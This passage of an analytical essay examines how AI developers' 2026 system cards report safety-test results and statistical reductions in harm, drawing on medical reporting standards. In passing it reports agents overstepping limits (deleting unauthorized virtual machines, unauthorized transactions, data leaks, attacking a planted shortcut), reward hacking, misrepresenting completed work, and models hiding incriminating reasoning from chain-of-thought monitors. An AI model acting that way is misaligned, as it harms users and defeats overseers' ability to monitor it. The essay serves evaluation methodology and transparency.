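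OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) applies the exact paired McNemar test to the model and its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. In these categories, converted to failure rates, the newer model scored worse:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in failures | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 13.3% | 29.7% | +123% | yes |
| Sexual content | 14.3% | 19.4% | +36% | yes |
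| Hate | 9.6% | 17.3% | +80% | no |
| Sexual content involving minors | 15.5% | 19.0% | +23% | no |
| Extremism | 0% | 5.7% | undefined | no |

A 36 percent rise is significant here and an 80 percent rise isn't, presumably because the categories have different numbers of prompts. The card doesn't give those numbers, but the one for extremism can be estimated. GPT-5.3 Instant had no failures in that category, so six by the new model would have made the difference significant at the 5 percent level. The new model therefore had at most five, which, given its score, means there were at most 88 prompts. If OpenAI scored each prompt once for every model, only 53 prompts, with three failures, would fit all the published scores.

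OpenAI describes the two models as "comparable" in every category without a significant change. That description is too strong for extremism. Three failures against none is compatible with no change, but a test with 53 prompts would also miss many serious regressions.

Pairing works less well when a model's answers vary from run to run, because two models with the same weaknesses can then fail on different prompts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can also respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37 to 57 percent in early November. Testers who compare a new model's answers with stored answers from an old one could mistake such a shift for a difference between the models, so it is safer to run both at the same time.

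### Running more trials

The most direct remedy for a low event count is to run more trials. This assumes that the extra trials are independent and resemble the use the developer cares about, and that the grader is accurate enough for the rate in question. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless outputs would make a fall from 0.1 to 0.05 percent look like a fall from 0.2 to 0.15 percent. Detecting the fall would then take about 86,000 prompts per model instead of 37,000.

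Public competitions produce many attempts. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If participants had spread their 5.7 million attempts evenly over the 26 models, even a rate of 0.3 percent would correspond to more than 600 successes.

But those attempts came from 4,508 people, an average of about 1,260 each. Kaur argues that an attacker who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial. By that standard, the competition had thousands of trials.

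### Making the test harder

If a harder test raises the baseline from 0.1 to 10 percent, detecting a halving takes about 340 prompts per model instead of 37,000. OpenAI built the benchmark used for its McNemar results for this reason, after its earlier tests had become saturated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists HarmBench as saturated too, but its results come from 81 models that received the 400 requests directly. The original version wraps the same requests in 16 kinds of attack, which make them harder to refuse.

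Gray Swan's tracker keeps its prompts private so that developers can't train on them, and the newest models still sometimes fail its jailbreak tests. On the chemical weapons test, single attempts succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3 percent against GPT-6.2 Sol. On the biological weapons test, the rates were 2.9 and 3.3 percent. These rates are measurably above zero, but small differences between them are still hard to establish. Confirming the difference between the two models would take about 2,800 independent attempts per model on the chemical test and about 23,000 on the biological test.

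On the tracker's test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, the best models' rates are again near zero. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios with five runs of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, averaged over the scenarios. If one scenario had only one variant, a single cheating run in it would be enough to produce that figure.

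The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests with a new one that applies common adversarial techniques. It also scores models on harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. A model can therefore raise its score by answering more harmless requests, even if its harmful outputs don't fall, so only the refusal rate on harmful requests is suitable for calculating a reduction in harm.

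Testers can also measure an attacker's effort instead of a rate. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the testers could not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost is a good way to compare weak safeguards, but when testers can't jailbreak a model, they learn only a lower limit that depends on how hard they tried, so two such models are as hard to compare as two zero counts.

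Relying on any harder test means assuming that an improvement on difficult inputs carries over to ordinary ones. The probes gave uneven results for Sonnet 5, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

A high success rate doesn't make a test informative either. In an invented example from Kaur, an attack campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. The campaign is therefore nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. A failure is as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output are for a rate of 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent. But if the campaign also breaks 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure favors the acceptable model by a factor of only 1.5. To find out which kind of test they have, developers need to run it on models they already know to be unsafe and on ones they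 consider acceptable.

### Extrapolating to rarer outputs

Even when a model refuses a prompt, it had some probability of answering harmfully. Testers can estimate that probability by sampling many answers or, for a specific harmful text, calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities. Jones and colleagues use the largest of these probabilities to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much bigger set is to produce a harmful answer. They found that the negative logarithm of the largest probabilities shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

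Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 percent have at least a 0.01 percent chance of a harmful answer and the top 0.1 percent have at least a 0.1 percent chance. The negative natural logarithms of these chances are 9.21 and 6.91, so the second is 0.75 times the first. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more, once for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, gives 3.89, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have about a 2 percent chance.

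Such forecasts are sensitive to the few highest values. If the top 0.1 percent had a threshold of 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the forecast would nearly triple to 5.9 percent. Jones and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting a line to the ten highest values, but they still list the sensitivity as a limitation.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 to 90,000 prompts, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that failures are coming, but not to measure a halving of the rate. If two models' forecasts can each be off by a factor of ten, their ratio can be off by a factor of 100. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and an attacker who adapts to the model would violate that assumption. They checked the method only up to a thousandfold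 increase in scale.

Angell and colleagues estimate something narrower, the probability of a harmful answer to one given prompt. Their method, importance sampling, draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 250 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or 0.01 percent. It is based on 250 harmful answers, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain an average of 0.05. Real weights vary a lot, so the gain is smaller in practice. Angell and colleagues matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

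The method requires access to the model's weights, a reliable grader, and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. The evidence for it is also weakest at the lowest rates, because Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt and left out prompts that produced no harmful answer in those samples.

A precise estimate for one prompt also may not apply to a slightly different one. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. With the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings, it was 0.15 percent. Developers who measure a reduction on one wording would therefore know little about the reduction on another, so they still need to test many different prompts when they use importance sampling.

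For still rarer events, the result can depend on the choice of estimator. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied how often a particular token, a word or piece of a word, became a small model's top choice, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for input texts that triggered the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability.

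Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, six steps with a one-in-ten chance each multiply to a one-in-a-million chance. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the overestimating method could score better when underestimates were penalized heavily.

That ranking may not suit someone measuring a reduction. If an estimator returned zero for a new model only because its search had failed, the developer would see a 100 percent reduction that never happened. An overestimate would do less damage if it inflated both models' rates by the same factor, because that factor would cancel from the rate ratio.

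## Do published safety reports let readers judge a reduction?

System cards from 2026 let readers judge a reduction for some tests, because they give the counts behind both rates, or at least both rates and a margin of error. But they also include prominent claims that give only a single multiple or percentage. Experiments in medicine suggest that a benefit looks larger when it is reported this way than when it is reported as the difference between the two rates.

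### How people read relative and absolute figures

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, combined 83 comparisons from 35 studies. Health professionals and consumers saw the same risk or benefit in different formats. In some studies each group saw one format, and in others the same people saw both.

The review gives the example of a drug that cuts the share of people who break a hip within three years from 10 to 5 percent. A doctor could call this a 50 percent reduction (the relative format) or a fall of 5 percentage points (the absolute format), or could say that 20 people need to take the drug to prevent one of them from breaking a hip. Even the review's plain-language summary uses "Five per cent less would suffer a fracture" to mean a fall of 5 percentage points.

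These are the pooled results, with 95 percent intervals. They are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the first format scored higher:

| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
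| Absolute against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well but found the relative ones more persuasive. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, about 75 percent of people who see the relative figure find it more persuasive than the average person finds the absolute one. People understood the number needed to treat least well, which is a reason to be careful with figures like "one successful attack avoided per 933 attempts".

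People understood the results of diagnostic and screening tests better as natural frequencies, such as 5 in 1,000, than as percentages. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) ran a randomized trial on decisions about statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, they suggest that natural frequencies are probably also the best way to present a treatment's effects.

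All of this evidence concerns health, and Cochrane rated its quality as moderate. None of the 35 studies measured what people did afterward or included policy makers, who are among the intended readers of AI safety reports. Professionals and consumers did not differ overall in the review, so expertise may not make readers of system cards less susceptible to the effect either. The effect could still be much larger or smaller for someone choosing a model for a company than for someone choosing a drug for themselves.

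### One vaccine, 95 percent and 0.84 points

COVID-19 vaccines set off a public argument over whether to report relative or absolute reductions. *Considerations in Understanding Vaccine Effectiveness* examines the original trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, in which 162 of 18,325 people who received a placebo caught COVID-19, compared with 8 of 18,198 who received the vaccine. The relative reduction is 95.1 percent, and the absolute reduction is 0.84 percentage points, or one case avoided per 119 people vaccinated.

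The rate in the placebo group was only 0.88 percent, but it is based on 162 cases, so the relative reduction is well measured. Brown (2021), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine Clinical Trials*, reports a 95 percent interval of 90.0 to 97.6 percent for that reduction.

Brown puts the absolute reduction at 0.7 percentage points, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.83, which just excludes the other paper's 0.84. The two papers probably divided by different numbers of participants. A difference of 154 cases is 0.84 percent of about 18,300 people and 0.7 percent of about 22,000. The choice of denominator hardly affects the relative reduction, because it changes both rates by nearly the same factor.

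Brown argues that leaving out absolute reductions biases how people interpret the trials. Correia and Matias (2021), in *COVID-19 vaccines*, object to treating the absolute reduction as a property of the vaccine, since it also depends on the participants' risk. If four times as many people in the placebo group had caught the disease and the vaccine had worked equally well, the absolute reduction would have been about 3.4 percentage points, or one case avoided per 30 people vaccinated. Correia and Matias recommend multiplying the relative reduction by the risk in the population a doctor is considering.

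That advice works if the relative reduction stays the same at different levels of risk, as Correia and Matias say it does for statins, blood pressure drugs and aspirin. The uneven results of Anthropic's probes suggest that the advice is less reliable for AI safeguards.

An absolute figure can also mislead on its own. According to Full Fact's *The Lancet didn’t say Covid-19 vaccines are only 1% effective*, a Facebook post claimed that the vaccines' effectiveness had dropped from 98 to 1 percent. An article in the medical journal *The Lancet* had argued for publishing absolute reductions, which were around 1 to 2 percentage points, alongside the relative ones. The post presented the difference between the two measures as a drop in effectiveness.

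### What medical trials have to report

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* is a 30-item checklist for reports of randomized trials. For each main outcome, authors should give the number of people analyzed and the result in each group, along with the size of the effect and its precision, such as a 95 percent confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, they should give both the absolute and the relative effect. They should also explain how they set the sample size, which outcomes they chose in advance, and which analyses they added later. Listing the planned outcomes and the added analyses would help readers of AI reports too, because a developer that measures one update in three ways can otherwise pick the most flattering percentage for its headline.

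*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the 2010 version of these rules, explains why authors should report both relative and absolute effects. Relative effects are easier to apply to groups with a different level of risk, but on their own they can lead readers to overestimate a treatment's effect when the outcome is rare.

It quotes a model sentence of about 60 words that gives the counts, the risk ratio, the difference in percentage points and the uncertainty. The sentence comes from a trial of two kinds of drug that reduce stomach acid. Within 90 days, 2,459 of 13,415 patients (18.3 percent) died in the hospital with one kind, compared with 2,333 of 13,356 (17.5 percent) with the other. The risk ratio was 1.05, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.10, and the difference was 0.93 percentage points, with an interval of −0.01 to 1.88. That difference is larger than 18.3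 minus 17.5, presumably because the researchers adjusted for patients being grouped by hospital.

Most medical researchers don't follow the rule. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8 to 20 percent of trials gave both effects. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that 8 percent gave both with confidence intervals, and argues that the rate in each group plus either effect can be enough. For AI tests, exact counts for both models would also be enough, since a reader could calculate either measure from them. To account for clustering, the reader would also need the number of harmful outputs in each scenario.

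### Kaur's audit and template

Kaur looked for exact numerators and denominators for harm rates in nine documents on frontier models that four AI companies published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result had both, presumably the Claude 2 result of 4 flagged prompts out of 328. None of the documents gave the information about clustering that a reader would need to interpret a rate. Kaur calls this review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately.

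Kaur also proposes a template with 22 fields for tests that find no harmful outputs. The simplest fields are the type of harm, what counts as one trial, the number of trials and harmful outputs, and how many responses the testers sampled per prompt. Others cover the upper confidence bound, the correlation between related prompts, and the smallest change the test could have detected. The developer then states the strongest claim that the test supports. If a harm might occur once in 10,000 responses and a test of 520 prompts finds no harmful outputs, the developer can claim only that the rate is probably below 1 in 174. Kaur wants laboratories to write that instead of "no harmful outputs observed".

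One field is a threshold for how strong the evidence has to be. It follows from two judgments that developers rarely publish:

1. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Releasing the model is the better bet only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L.
2. Let O be the odds that the model is unsafe before the test. A clean result multiplies these odds by a factor Λ (lambda), which is the chance of a clean result from an unsafe model divided by the chance of one from an acceptable model.
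3. The test therefore justifies a release only if Λ is at most 1/(L × O).

Suppose an unsafe release does 100 times as much harm as a delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as acceptable. To justify release, the test result must then be at most 0.01 times as likely from an unsafe model as from an acceptable one (Λ ≤ 0.01). If an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many, the developer needs to run 915 prompts without a failure. If the unsafe model's failure rate is 0.1 percent, the number rises to 9,204, and at 0.01 percent it is 92,097. A developer that put the initial chance of an unsafe model at 10 percent instead of 50 would need only about 480 prompts at the 1 percent failure rate. If reports stated the relative harm (L) and the initial odds (O), readers could see how much of the case for release comes from the developer's initial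 confidence.

Laboratories already hold the counts the template needs, but Kaur's claim that they hold all the data it needs is doubtful for some other fields. Two of these are the rates at which the test draws harmful outputs from a model known to be unsafe and from an acceptable one, and Kaur admits that the rate for the acceptable model is hard to estimate. A laboratory claiming a reduction would also need to provide a second set of entries for the baseline and, if both models answered the same prompts, the counts for McNemar's test.

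### What the 2026 cards let a reader calculate

Cards published since the audit are more informative. Anthropic gives margins of error for its single-turn tests and the numbers of attempts and scenarios for many of its agent tests, so a reader can check its remark that two results are indistinguishable from noise. The card for GPT-5.5 Instant marked the changes that passed McNemar's test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include further tests and intervals, but how much a reader can work out varies from claim to claim. This table uses only the figures in its first column:

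| Claim | Percent change | Percentage points | Allowance for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: 2 successful attacks in 2,800, against 5 for Opus 5 | −60 | −0.11 | can be calculated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: disallowed sexual content up from 0.05% to 0.07%, statistically significant | +40 | +0.02 | a test result |
| GPT-6 Astra: resistance to indirect prompt injection up from 96.23% to 99.79% | −94 (failures) | −3.56 | none |
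| GPT-6 Astra: 53% fewer flags for severe misbehavior | −53 | unknown | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: safeguards block ten times more | unknown | unknown | none |

The third claim is much stronger than it looks, because the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of what it was.

### "Ten times more" blocked

In the summary of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI writes that the cybersecurity safeguards for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. The remaining harm depends on the activity the safeguards miss, which this figure does not measure.

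Suppose that the amount of harmful activity stays the same and that everything the safeguards block is harmful. A tenfold increase in blocking could then mean any of these:

| Share blocked before | Share blocked after | Fall in harmful activity that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 50% | 47% |
| 9% | 90% | 89% |

The second assumption is probably wrong, too. OpenAI says that the safeguards can create friction for benign users, and it lets them retry blocked prompts on less capable models. If the old safeguards blocked 10 requests, all harmful, and the new ones block 100, of which 85 are legitimate, the number of harmful requests blocked has risen only from 10 to 15. To judge the improvement, a reader would need to know the share of harmful requests and the share of legitimate requests that each system blocks.

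### "Absolute rates remain low"

The same summary reports that in agentic coding tasks, GPT-5.6 showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, "though absolute rates remain low". That sentence doesn't give the size of the increase, so readers can't tell from it whether the rate doubled or rose tenfold.

Whether a rate is low enough depends partly on how severe the behavior is. In the body of the card, OpenAI describes a user who had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, killed their active processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. At a rate of one such case per 100,000 tasks, a service that handled 10 million tasks a day would have 100 cases daily.

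The card's section on disallowed content is far more useful. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labeled the replies automatically. It compared the results with a simulation of GPT-5.5 made the same way. Two categories changed significantly. Sexual content rose by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent, and disallowed responses about mental health fell by "roughly 40%", from 0.03 to 0.02 percent.

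With both rates, readers can see that the rise amounts to 2 more violations per 10,000 replies. They can also estimate the size of the test, since a change from 0.05 to 0.07 percent passes OpenAI's threshold only with about 80,000 replies per model, or roughly 40 violations for one model and 57 for the other. But the rounding is so coarse that the two printed rates for mental health are consistent with any reduction from zero to 57 percent.

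OpenAI also states that it used a significance level of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing several categories. At that level, each category with no real change has up to a 10 percent chance of looking significant. With ten such categories, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 65 percent, so one of the two changes could easily be a false alarm.

OpenAI checked the simulation by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with GPT-5.5's real traffic. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior in ChatGPT. The second error is larger than the falls OpenAI reports for that behavior, which are 10 percent for concealed uncertainty and about 30 percent for misrepresenting completed work. Comparing two simulations removes the errors they share, so the falls may still be real, but their size in actual use is uncertain.

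### "Half as many flags"

Two months later, OpenAI reported an improvement on the equivalent measure in relative terms. According to its September summary, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The July summary had reported a deterioration in absolute terms. Judging by the medical experiments, both choices make the results look better. This need not be deliberate, and the body of the September card does add that the prevalence of this behavior is "very low".

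Astra had about 53 percent fewer flags than Sol. That would fit 15 flags for Sol and 7 for Astra, a difference that chance could explain, or 150 and 70, a difference too large for chance to explain. Either pair could count as very low prevalence in 54,000 tasks.

The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's serious cases than of Sol's. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI judged misalignment by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor therefore caught a fifth fewer of Astra's serious cases, the true reduction would be about 41 percent instead of 53. OpenAI stresses that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, so the effect in ordinary work may be smaller.

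### Which version of the system do users get?

One table in the OpenAI card for Astra gives two baselines for the same comparison. Testers placed agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and looked for unintended outcomes. They ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask the user for approval:

| Outcome | Without policy, Sol to Astra | Change | With policy, Sol to Astra | Change |
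|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% to 3.4% | −82% | 8.0% to 3.0% | −63% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% to 6.8% | −82% | 7.4% to 4.3% | −42% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% to 4.3% | −70% | 8.8% to 4.5% | −49% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% to 0.0% | −100% | 0.0% to 0.0% | undefined |

The policy is on by default, so someone switching from Sol to Astra should expect something closer to 63 percent than 82 percent. The first comparison is a better measure of the model itself. OpenAI labels both clearly, so readers can choose between them.

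The card is less clear about Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0 percent for Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra, a reduction of 69 percent. OpenAI describes the Astra version in this test as "safeguards-enabled" and doesn't use that label for Sol. If Sol ran without comparable safeguards, the 69 percent reflects both a better model and added safeguards.

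### Zeros and small counts

OpenAI interprets some of its zero results cautiously. In one test, the company gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut they weren't supposed to use. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Six days after publication, the company expanded its discussion of the questions such results don't answer.

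The card doesn't give the number of runs, but readers can work out a rough upper bound on the attack rate from another figure in it. Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2 percent of runs of the same kind. Even one case in fewer than 400 runs would round to at least 0.3 percent, so there must have been at least 400. If the zero comes from those runs and they were independent, the rule of three puts the attack rate below 0.75 percent.

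The GPT-5.6 card also warns about small counts. A monitor scored lower with the new model on a test of spotting false promises to keep working in the background. OpenAI explains that the apparent decline is highly uncertain because each data point contained only two to five such promises, and that some of the error bars are misleadingly small.

The most complete counts in that card come from Irregular, an outside security firm, and concern hacking ability instead of harmful outputs. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Its results for GPT-5.5, listed by difficulty, add up to 11 of 205. The new model's success rate is therefore 1.8 times the old one's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.9 to 3.7. Irregular described the new model as "on-par or slightly stronger", although the ratio alone could have supported "nearly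 doubled". The counts let readers see the reason for that caution, since the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference between the models.
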